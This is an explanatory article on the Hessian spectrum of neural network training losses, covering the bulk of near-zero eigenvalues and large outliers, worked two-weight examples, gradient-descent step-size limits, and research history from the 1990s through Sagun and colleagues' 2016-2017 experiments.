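# The Hessian spectrum of trained neural networks: a bulk near zero and a few large outliers

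## The Hessian of a training loss and what its eigenvalues measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small network has a few thousand, and some language models have more than 100 billion. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training examples. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first derivatives give the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the second derivatives give its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction.

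Curvature affects how large a step training can safely take and how far the weights can move without making the fit worse. In trained networks, the loss curves steeply along a few directions and hardly at all along most others.

### Definitions

Take a network with M weights, collected in a vector w, and N training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. The network turns xᵢ into an output f(w, xᵢ), and a function ℓ, for instance half the squared difference between output and target, scores the result. The training loss is the average score:

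L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The gradient ∇L is the vector of the M first derivatives of L. A critical point is a point in weight space where the gradient is zero, and it may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian H is the M × M matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector v that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, all its eigenvalues are real and it has M perpendicular eigenvectors. Grosse and Ba use this fact in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8* to read the shape of a loss from its Hessian.

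The second-order Taylor approximation gives these numbers their meaning. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

If δ is a step of length t along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion is ½λt². The eigenvalue is therefore the second derivative of the loss along that direction. Around a minimum with only positive eigenvalues, the surfaces of equal loss are approximately ellipsoids whose axes point along the eigenvectors. Larger eigenvalues correspond to shorter axes, because a smaller step in those directions raises the loss by the same amount.

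The signs of the eigenvalues also help classify critical points. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. If some are zero and none are negative, the signs don't determine the type. For example, w⁴ has a minimum at w = 0 and −w⁴ has a maximum there, but both have second derivative zero at that point.

The Hessian of a network with M weights has M eigenvalues, which make up its spectrum. The spectral density is the distribution of these eigenvalues, or the share of them near each value. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao define it in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) as a sum of infinitely narrow spikes, one at each eigenvalue, each with weight 1/M. To get a smooth curve, they replace every spike with a narrow bell curve, whose variance is 0.00001 in their experiments.

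### The bulk and the outliers

In a trained network, almost all the eigenvalues usually lie in a bulk at or near zero, and a few outliers, mostly large and positive, lie far from it. Researchers saw the first signs of this in small networks around 1990, and Sagun (2016) gave the description its present form in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. The meaning of "bulk" varies slightly between papers. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, describe a bulk made up mostly of zeros, while Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, exclude exact zeros and use the word only for the small nonzero eigenvalues.

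Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, describe this density as positively skewed, meaning that it has a long, thin tail on the right. For example, Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, studied a network with k inputs and k hidden neurons that has to reproduce the outputs of another network of the same shape. They derived formulas for every eigenvalue at the weights that do this perfectly. For k = 100 there are 10,000 weights, and the formulas put 4,950 eigenvalues at about 0.09, 99 at about 0.25 and 4,850 at about 0.41. The other 101 lie between 15 and 26. These outliers are about one per cent of the eigenvalues and make up about half of their sum. The bulk sits at small positive values, so it is near zero only by comparison with the outliers.

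The skew also makes the density hard to plot. If a network has ten million weights and ten outliers, the outliers hold a millionth of the density, which is too little to see on a linear vertical axis. A logarithmic axis makes them visible.

### A model with two weights

Two weights are enough to produce a steep direction and a flat one. Let the model multiply its weights a and b, so that f = ab, and give it one training example with target 1. With half the squared error as the score, the loss is

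L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² / 2

*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) gives a formula for the eigenvalues of this loss's Hessian, including when a and b are vectors. In the two-weight case, they are easy to find by hand. The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)), which is zero wherever ab = 1 and also at a = b = 0. The second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed second derivative is 2ab − 1.

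At a = b = 1 the model fits its example exactly. Both rows of the Hessian there are (1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Raising both weights to 1.1 makes the output 1.21 and the loss about 0.022. Raising a to 1.1 and lowering b to 0.9 makes the output 0.99 and the loss 0.00005. The two moves have the same length, but the first increases the loss more than 400 times as much.

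The zero eigenvalue arises because this minimum lies on a curve of minima. Every pair with ab = 1, such as (2, 0.5) or (4, 0.25), gives the same output and zero loss. At (1, 1) the direction (1, −1) is tangent to the curve. The loss stays at zero along the curve but rises to t⁴/2 at the point (1 + t, 1 − t) on the tangent, because the line slowly leaves the curve. The Hessian captures only second-order changes in the loss, which are zero along both paths. A minimum whose Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate.

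Real networks contain many such curves. The common ReLU neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Arjevani and Field point out that multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the network's output. So each hidden neuron supplies a direction along which the loss stays constant.

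At a = b = 0 the rows of the Hessian are (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are +1 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1), so the origin is a saddle. The loss falls as the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises as they move away with opposite signs.

The point a = b = 0.5 lies halfway between the saddle and the minimum. The Hessian there has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25), with eigenvalues 0.75 along (1, −1) and −0.25 along (1, 1). The gradient is (−0.375, −0.375), so gradient descent moves straight towards (1, 1), along the direction with the negative eigenvalue. On the line a = b = t, the eigenvalue in that direction is 3t² − 1, which turns positive at t ≈ 0.58. Until then, the negative eigenvalue means only that the downhill slope is still getting steeper.

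### Gauss-Newton term and residual term

The chain rule splits any such Hessian into two parts. Write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the network's output. For a single example with a single output, the gradient of the score is ℓ′∇f. Differentiating once more with the product rule gives

∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

where ∇f ∇fᵀ is the matrix of all products of two first derivatives of the output. Averaging over the examples gives the Hessian of the loss:

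H = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ″ᵢ ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇²fᵢ

The sum with ℓ″ is the Gauss-Newton term, and the sum with ℓ′ is the residual term. Deng and colleagues call them the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian. For a network with C outputs, ∇fᵢ becomes a C × M matrix of first derivatives, and ℓ″ becomes a C × C matrix of second derivatives of the score.

The usual scores, squared error and the cross-entropy loss for classification, are convex functions of the output, so ℓ″ is never negative. For any direction v, the curvature that the Gauss-Newton term contributes is then

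vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ″ᵢ (∇fᵢ · v)²

where G stands for the term. This is a sum of squares with non-negative factors. The Gauss-Newton term therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative eigenvalue of the full Hessian has to come from the residual term.

In the two-weight model, ∇f = (b, a), ℓ″ = 1 and ℓ′ = ab − 1. The Gauss-Newton term has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The residual term is ab − 1 times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its eigenvalues are ab − 1 and −(ab − 1). At the three points above, both terms have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their eigenvalues simply add up:

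| Point (a, b) | Direction | Gauss-Newton term | Residual term | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The residual term vanishes at (1, 1) because the model fits its example there and ℓ′ is zero. The same holds for any network that fits every training example exactly under squared error. Real training usually stops short of an exact fit, but Sagun and colleagues argue that the residual term is still negligible late in training if the values of ℓ′ are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. They assume this lack of correlation without proving it. In their small networks, the negative eigenvalues at the end of training were orders of magnitude smaller than the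 large positive ones, which is consistent with the assumption.

It can fail elsewhere. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates very large negative eigenvalues for a language model with 120 billion weights. The researchers computed the estimate on a standard text collection, without knowing what data OpenAI had trained the model on, and took the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model had not memorised the text. Researchers also use the split to find where the outliers come from. Papyan's *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces them to the Gauss-Newton term.

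### Counting the zero eigenvalues

The form of the Gauss-Newton term alone guarantees many zero eigenvalues in a network with more weights than examples. Each example contributes one matrix ℓ″∇f ∇fᵀ, which is zero in every direction perpendicular to ∇f. The N gradients ∇fᵢ span at most N dimensions of the M-dimensional weight space, so at least M − N independent directions are perpendicular to all of them and have zero curvature in this term. Sagun and colleagues use this count to explain why so many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero or close to it.

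With C outputs, each example contributes up to C directions, so the guaranteed number of zero eigenvalues drops to M − CN. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives a slightly sharper bound. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most N times the rank of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a softmax classifier with C classes, that rank is at most C − 1, because the predicted probabilities add up to one.

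The two-weight model has M = 2 and N = 1, and its Gauss-Newton term has a zero eigenvalue at every point. The Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at (0.5, 0.5), because the residual term contributes curvature in the direction where the Gauss-Newton term has none. The Gauss-Newton term's count of zero eigenvalues applies to the Hessian exactly only where the residual term is zero, and approximately where it is small.

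Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a matching result for the Hessian itself. Fitting the training set exactly means solving N equations, f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ, for M weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension. The weights with zero loss therefore form a smooth surface of M − N dimensions. At each point on it, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and M − N zero eigenvalues, whose directions are tangent to the surface. In the two-weight model, the surface is the curve ab = 1, and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue. The proof assumes squared error and a network that depends smoothly on its weights, which rules out ReLU, and it may require an arbitrarily small change to the targets. It also requires that zero loss be attainable, which Cooper shows is true for a suitable smooth neuron once the last hidden layer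 has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) contains a similar theorem for linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between. It states that at a global minimum, the number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian equals the dimension of the surface of minima. The model f = ab is the smallest linear network of this kind.

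The bound guarantees zero eigenvalues in the Gauss-Newton term only when the network has more than CN weights. MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, gives CN = 600,000. A network with a million weights must then have at least 400,000 zero eigenvalues in this term, but one with half a million weights need not have any. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so CN is over a billion, far more than the roughly ten million weights in the networks that Ghorbani and colleagues studied. Even where the bound guarantees some zeros, it allows up to CN positive eigenvalues of any size, and the measured outliers are far fewer than that. A full explanation of the bulk therefore needs something about the data or the network beyond the number of examples.

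### What the eigenvalues do to gradient descent

Gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeatedly replaces w with w − s∇L(w), where s is the step size, or learning rate. Its behaviour is easiest to work out on a quadratic loss, whose Hessian H is the same everywhere. Let w* be the minimum and e = w − w* the remaining error. The gradient is He, so one step turns e into e − sHe. If e points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then He = λe and the new error is

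(1 − sλ) e

A general error is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and each component independently shrinks or grows by its own factor, which is (1 − sλ)ᵗ after t steps.

When sλ is below 1, the error shrinks steadily, and when sλ equals 1, it disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than the last. Above 2, each step lands further away, and the error grows without limit. As s increases, the error first starts to grow in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which researchers often call the sharpness. Gradient descent on a quadratic therefore diverges when s is greater than 2 / sharpness.

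*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, which puts the step size limit at 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 along the steep direction and by 0.91 along the shallow one, so both errors die out. With 0.11, the factor along the steep direction is −1.2. After 50 steps, that error is about 9,000 times its original size, while the error along the shallow direction has shrunk to 0.3 per cent of its original size. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter) recommends a step size of 1 / sharpness, half the limit, as safe and close to the best.

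When the spectrum is skewed, this limit slows training, because a few outliers restrict the step size for all the other directions. Suppose the quadratic had a third eigenvalue of 0.001. At a step size of 0.09, the error along that direction would shrink by a factor of 0.99991 per step and take about 7,700 steps to halve. Along a direction with eigenvalue zero, the factor is exactly 1, so the weights never move from where they started.

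In the two-weight model, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1), where the limit on the step size is 1, and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), where the limit is about 0.47. With a step size of 0.6, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), but a small disturbance would drive it away from (2, 0.5), even though both points give the same output.

The loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic, and only near a given point, so 2 / sharpness is a local limit on the step size. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), large-scale training often exceeds this limit without becoming unstable. The same can happen with the two-weight loss. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* includes a run that starts from weights of 20 and 0.07, where the sharpness is about 400 and the limit is 0.005. Gradient descent converged with a step size of 0.0099, nearly twice the limit, but diverged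 when the step was slightly larger. At 0.0099 it can settle only where a² + b² is below about 202, so it had to reach a much flatter region before converging.

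## The first evidence, 1990 to 1998

Researchers in the 1990s studied the Hessian because training was slow. They wanted to know what caused the large eigenvalues that limit the step size, and how to get rid of them. They derived the exact spectrum for a single artificial neuron and measured parts of the spectrum in small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Some later papers credit them with finding a bulk near zero, which is more than their results showed.

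### A single linear neuron

At the 1990 NIPS conference, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, solved the simplest case, a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and applies no nonlinearity. (Yann LeCun printed his name both as "Le Cun" and as "LeCun" in these years.) The neuron has N inputs, one weight for each, and p training examples. N therefore counts inputs here, as in the original paper, whereas the previous section used it for the number of examples. The output for an input vector x is w · x, and the loss is half the mean squared error:

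L(w) = (1/2p) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Differentiating twice gives

H = (1/p) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

The output is linear in the weights, so its second derivatives with respect to them are zero. The residual term is therefore zero, and the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton term. That term depends only on the inputs, not on the weights or targets, so the spectrum does not change during training.

Each entry of H is the average product of two inputs. Le Cun and colleagues call H the covariance matrix of the inputs, although a strict covariance matrix subtracts each input's mean and H does not. These means produce the outlier.

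To find the eigenvalues, Le Cun and colleagues assumed that the input values are independent random numbers with the same mean m and variance v. They let N and p grow together with the ratio α = p/N fixed. The spectrum then has up to three parts.

If there are fewer examples (p) than inputs (N), N − p eigenvalues are exactly zero, by the same counting argument as in the previous section. They form a spike at zero in the spectral density, with weight 1 − p/N.

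Most of the other eigenvalues fill a continuous band with density

ρ(λ) = α √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πvλ)

between the edges

λ± = v (1 ± √α)² / α

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. It does not depend on the mean m. With unlimited examples, the two edges meet at v, and every eigenvalue in the band equals v. The band has width only because the number of examples is limited, so the inputs happen to vary more along some directions than others, even though the underlying distribution has the same variance in every direction.

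If m is not zero, one more eigenvalue appears far above the band. With unlimited examples it equals Nm² + v, so it grows linearly with the number of inputs, N.

### The spectrum for 200 inputs

Suppose the neuron has 200 inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 800 examples. Then α = 4, m = 0.5 and v = 0.25. The band contains 199 eigenvalues and runs from 0.25 × (1 − 2)² / 4 ≈ 0.06 to 0.25 × (1 + 2)² / 4 ≈ 0.56. The outlier is at about 200 × 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 50, about 90 times the upper edge of the band. No eigenvalue is zero, because there are more examples than inputs.

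The outlier's eigenvector is approximately (1, 1, …, 1), the direction that raises all the weights together. In a typical example about 100 of the 200 inputs are 1, so adding 0.01 to every weight raises the output by about 1 on every example. Adding 0.01 to half the weights and subtracting it from the other half moves the weights the same distance, but the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.07.

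Subtracting 0.5 from every input removes the outlier. The inputs become −0.5 or +0.5, with mean zero and the same variance, so the band does not move and now contains all 200 eigenvalues.

Le Cun and colleagues checked the formula on neurons with finitely many inputs. For N = 200 inputs, each −1 or +1, they averaged the eigenvalue histograms of 100 random training sets, once with α = 0.6 and once with α = 4. The histograms stayed within the predicted edges and followed the predicted curve, even though the formula is exact only for infinitely many inputs.

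The check used independent inputs, as the derivation does. Le Cun and colleagues warn that correlated inputs might produce a quite different spectrum. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for instance, usually have similar brightness, so the band formula can't be expected to describe a neuron that takes images as input.

The result also applies beyond one neuron. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) point out in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* that it holds generally for symmetric matrices that are sums of outer products of random vectors, such as the xxᵀ terms in the formula for H. The Gauss-Newton term of any network with one output and squared error is also a sum of outer products, with the gradients of the output in place of the inputs. The Marchenko-Pastur law would describe its bulk if those gradients behaved like independent random vectors. That assumption needs testing, because the gradients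 in a real network depend on the same weights and on related examples.

### How the spectrum sets the learning time

With the step size set to 1 / sharpness, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to λmax/λ to shrink the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ. The slowest direction with any curvature takes λmax/λmin steps, where λmin is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Each step requires a pass through all p examples, so Le Cun and colleagues multiplied this ratio by α and defined the learning time as

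T = α λmax / λmin

For inputs with mean zero, λmax and λmin are the edges of the band, so T = α (1 + √α)² / (1 − √α)². The table gives T for inputs with variance 1. Le Cun and colleagues plotted the density for the ratios α = 0.6, 1.2, 4 and 16.

| Examples per input, α | Share of eigenvalues at zero | Band | λmax/λmin | Learning time T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.085 to 5.25 | 62 | 37 |
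| 1.2 | 0 | 0.008 to 3.66 | 482 | 578 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 9 | 36 |
| 5.83 | 0 | 0.34 to 2.00 | 5.8 | 34 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.56 to 1.56 | 2.8 | 44 |

Training is slowest when there are about as many examples as inputs (α = 1). There the lower edge of the band reaches zero, so some directions have very little curvature but still need to be learned, and the formula for the learning time T diverges. T is shortest at α = (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83. Beyond that, extra examples narrow the band only slightly, while each pass takes more computation. Le Cun and colleagues called it surprising that an optimal training set size exists.

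They also timed the training of a neuron with 100 inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and stopped each run when the loss came within 0.001 of its minimum. Averaged over 20 runs, the learning time peaked at α = 1, as predicted, and was shortest for α between 4 and 5, a little below the predicted 5.83.

The outlier affects the learning time T far more than the number of examples does. In the example with 200 inputs of 0 or 1, λmax/λmin is about 800 and T is about 3,200. Centring the inputs lowers T to 36.

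Le Cun and colleagues extended this advice to networks with several layers by a rougher argument. They treated each neuron as minimising its own loss, whose Hessian involves the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs, which are the outputs of other neurons. If those inputs have a non-zero mean, the Hessian should have a large eigenvalue proportional to the number of inputs. The logistic function, then a common nonlinearity, produces values between 0 and 1, so its mean output is usually positive, while the hyperbolic tangent produces values between −1 and 1 and can average near zero. The calculation helped explain why networks trained faster with the hyperbolic tangent, as practitioners already knew. For neurons with a non-zero mean output, Le Cun and colleagues suggested subtracting a running average of the output, or giving each neuron a learning rate inversely proportional to its number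 of inputs.

The calculated spectrum thus has a spike at zero, a band and an outlier, but for reasons that need not hold in a trained network. The spike requires fewer examples than weights, the outlier requires inputs with a non-zero mean, and neither depends on training.

### Bottou's remark on ravines

Arjevani and Field (2020) trace the skewed spectrum back to Bottou's *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks* (1991). They describe it as an early empirical study that revealed that local minima tend to be extremely ill-conditioned. A minimum is ill-conditioned when the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is many times the smallest.

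Bottou's paper is a theoretical analysis of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example instead of after a pass through the whole training set. It presents two convergence theorems and shows that several older learning algorithms are special cases of the method. The Hessian appears only in one remark about ordinary gradient descent, where Bottou warns that training may get stuck in an extremely ill-conditioned region, like a deep ravine. He describes such a region as a local minimum within the subspace of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues.

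On a quadratic loss, the weights in such a ravine have already reached the minimum along the steep directions. The remaining error lies along shallow directions, where every step is tiny, so training appears to have finished. Bottou adds that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent usually lets it escape the ravine, and cites Bourrely's 1989 study of training networks on a parallel computer.

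In this remark, Bottou assumes that some eigenvalues are much larger than others. He measured no eigenvalues in the paper and did not estimate how many are large or where the rest lie. The remark is good evidence that researchers already thought of the loss as steep in some directions and shallow in others.

### The largest eigenvalue of a digit network

Two years after the single-neuron calculation, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter computed the full Hessian of a working network that classified handwritten digits from a collection of the US standards institute NIST. The network had 64,638 connections but only 1,278 adjustable weights, because it reused the same weights at many positions in the image. The researchers computed the Hessian's roughly 1.6 million entries by changing the weights slightly and measuring the change in the gradient, averaged over 300 images. They then used a standard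 library routine to compute all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

They did this to test power iteration, a way of finding the largest eigenvalue with less computation. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length one and repeats. Any vector is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales every component by its own eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, the component along the first eigenvector grows 3.2 million times as much as the other in five rounds. The vector soon points along the top eigenvector, and the factor by which each multiplication stretches it approaches the eigenvalue. The method finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so it can return a negative one.

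Power iteration never needs the Hessian itself, only its product with a vector v, and two gradients are enough to approximate that:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)) / ε

for a small number ε. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter found that about ten rounds usually gave a good estimate. Each round takes two passes through the training set, or twenty passes in all. To save time, they also built a version that looks at one example at a time and keeps a running average. On 1,000 images it came within 10 per cent of the largest eigenvalue after fewer than 200 of them. On the 1,278-weight network, the full Hessian, ordinary power iteration and the running average agreed on the largest eigenvalue to within one per cent.

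The sharpness ranged from 80 to 250 in the 1,278-weight network, depending on the random initial weights, and from 250 to 400 in a second, fully connected network with 23,860 weights. The inverse of the sharpness gives predicted step sizes of 0.004 to 0.0125 for the first network and 0.0025 to 0.004 for the second. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter trained both networks at a range of step sizes and compared the errors after one to five passes. The predicted step size was very close to the best one.

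These numbers are for networks near their starting weights, because the recipe estimates the sharpness before training begins. The researchers suggested that the largest eigenvalue depends mainly on the architecture, the initial weights and simple statistics of the inputs. They saw signs that the best step size changes only slightly early in training, but thought long training runs might need a smaller one.

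LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter had all 1,278 eigenvalues of the first network but published only the largest. The rest would have shown whether this network had a bulk at zero, which the counting argument of the previous section could not explain. With 300 images and ten outputs, the Gauss-Newton term can have up to 3,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so that argument does not require any of the 1,278 to be zero.

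The paper's proposed method for faster training gives another clue about the largest eigenvalues. The method estimates the first few eigenvectors and uses a separate step size along each. In theory this speeds up training by the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the last one estimated, which the paper put between 3 and 10 for five eigenvectors in a typical network. So several eigenvalues were of comparable size, unlike in the linear neuron, where one was much larger than the rest.

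They also described how to find the smallest eigenvalue. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from every eigenvalue makes the smallest one the largest in absolute value, and power iteration then finds it. They thought its eigenvector would help remove unneeded weights, because moving along it raises the loss least. The paper reports no measurement of it.

### Redundant weights

Saarinen, Bramley and Cybenko (1993) studied shallow directions in *Ill-conditioning in neural network training problems*. Using analysis and experiments, they found that feedforward networks quite commonly have ill-conditioned Hessians. They traced this to redundancy, meaning that near a local minimum many different weight settings give almost the same function. They suggested that this redundancy can be considerable whether or not the network fits its examples well.

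The two-weight model f = ab makes the last point concrete. Give it two examples with the same input, one with target 0 and the other with target 2. No weights can satisfy both, and the average loss becomes

L(a, b) = ((ab − 1)² + 1) / 2

The lowest possible loss is 0.5, and the model reaches it wherever ab = 1. The added constant does not affect the Hessian, so the eigenvalues at a = b = 1 are still 2 and 0. The direction (1, −1) is flat because increasing a and decreasing b by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, and a poor fit does not change this.

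Saarinen, Bramley and Cybenko concluded that higher-order optimisation methods may not solve such problems more efficiently. Newton's method, the standard example, divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue. On an exact quadratic, this would remove the difference between steep and shallow directions. But when an eigenvalue is close to zero, the division magnifies any small error in the gradient, and the step can be much too long.

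Their work comes closest of any in this decade to the modern idea of a bulk, since redundant weights produce eigenvalues near zero. Ill-conditioning alone is much weaker evidence of a bulk, because one tiny eigenvalue is enough to make a Hessian ill-conditioned, whereas a bulk requires many.

### The spectrum in "Efficient Backprop"

*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) includes a Hessian spectrum of a multilayer network. The paper grew out of a talk, "The BackPropagation CookBook", at a 1996 workshop on practical tricks for training neural networks. It explains why those tricks work and argues that most classical second-order methods are impractical for large networks.

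The small network had shared weights and was trained on 320 handwritten digits. The plot shows how many eigenvalues have each size, and the label "big killers" marks the largest, which slow training down. The first eigenvalue is about eight times the eleventh. In the linear neuron with inputs of 0 or 1, the largest eigenvalue was about 90 times the next.

Le Cun and colleagues describe the typical spectrum as having a few small eigenvalues, "many medium ones" and a few very large ones. The very large ones resemble the outliers in later papers, but the rest do not match a bulk at zero, because most are medium-sized in their description. A single network trained on 320 images is also weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

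Arjevani (2026), in *The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, lists this paper first among the empirical studies that found a bulk concentrated near zero together with separate outliers. That description is accurate for the large eigenvalues, but the concentration at zero first becomes clear in the exact spectra that Sagun and colleagues computed from 2016 onwards.

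## Exact spectra of small networks, 2016 and 2017

In 2016, a short note by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun covered the part of the spectrum that the digit experiments of the 1990s had left unpublished. A larger group, again with Sagun as first author, released a longer paper in June 2017, which appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2018. Both groups trained similar small networks repeatedly, changing one thing between runs, and computed the full Hessian to see which eigenvalues moved.

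Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the Hessian with a 1994 method by Barak Pearlmutter, which multiplies a Hessian exactly by any vector. Researchers had previously used the difference of two gradients, which gives only an approximation. Multiplying the Hessian by (1, 0, …, 0) gives its first column, and M such products, one for each column, give the whole matrix.

### Two blobs of points

The simplest experiment used artificial data. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun drew points in the plane from two Gaussian distributions centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and trained networks to tell which distribution each point came from. The networks had two hidden layers of k ReLU neurons each and used the cross-entropy loss. Such a network has k² + 6k + 2 weights, including the constant added at each neuron. The five networks had 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 weights, which corresponds to k = 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18.

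After training, two eigenvalues were clear outliers. Larger networks had no more outliers, and their extra eigenvalues were all at or near zero. The two outliers therefore made up 11 per cent of the spectrum in the smallest network and less than half a per cent in the largest. This result is much more detailed than the ill-conditioning reported in the 1990s because it locates nearly all the eigenvalues, not only the extremes.

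With a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy, on the same data and architecture, the spectrum still had a few separate eigenvalues and a concentration at zero. Arjevani (2026) reran the two-blob experiment with Adam, a different training method that adapts the step size for each weight, and again found a large bulk near zero and a few positive outliers.

To measure how much random starting weights affect the largest eigenvalue, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained the same network on the same data more than 5,000 times from different random starting points and recorded that eigenvalue each time. The spread of those values shows how much of any later change could be due to chance.

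They then made the task harder by increasing the standard deviation of the blobs without moving their centres. As the blobs merged, the networks could no longer separate them perfectly, and the top two eigenvalues grew by more than the variation between restarts could explain. The weights had about the same overall size in all these runs, so larger weights alone could not explain the growth.

Part of the effect may come from the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, its second derivative ℓ″ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Because p stays away from 1 for points in the overlap, they contribute far more curvature to the Gauss-Newton term than points the network classifies confidently. Squared error has a constant ℓ″, so repeating the overlap experiment with that loss would separate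 this effect from the others.

### Growing networks on handwritten digits

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun also trained fully connected ReLU networks of increasing width on 1,000 MNIST digits, using full-batch gradient descent. At the end of training, the Hessians were extremely close to singular, and widening the hidden layers increased the concentration of eigenvalues at zero. When they replaced the digits with random patterns but kept the architecture, the spectrum looked very different both before and after training.

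In the 2017 paper, Sagun and colleagues repeated the width experiment more systematically. They trained four networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons, on 1,000 digits with the same step size. The networks had between 7,960 and 55,660 weights. The one with 30 hidden neurons had 23,860, the same number as the fully connected network whose sharpness LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter had measured about 25 years earlier.

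The largest eigenvalues, at most about 0.08, looked much the same in all four networks. When Sagun and colleagues plotted the negative eigenvalues against their share of the spectrum, those four curves also agreed. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the number of outliers stayed the same.

Some of the growth at zero occurs because the number of examples limits how many eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton term can be nonzero. With 1,000 examples and ten classes, the limit is 1,000 × 9 = 9,000, so in the network with 55,660 weights at least 46,660 of the term's eigenvalues, or 84 per cent, are zero. The smallest network has only 7,960 weights, so the limit doesn't force any of the term's eigenvalues to be zero. Sagun and colleagues found that the Hessian stays nearly singular even when the number of weights is comparable to the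 number of examples. A shortage of examples can't be the only cause, because in Arjevani's later experiments the bulk near zero persists when examples far outnumber weights, and also for the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution.

### Where training stops

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun warn that these spectra only approximately describe the curvature at a minimum. In the blob experiments they ended training when the gradient norm was around 0.0001, so the weights had not strictly reached a critical point. The Hessians also still had small negative eigenvalues.

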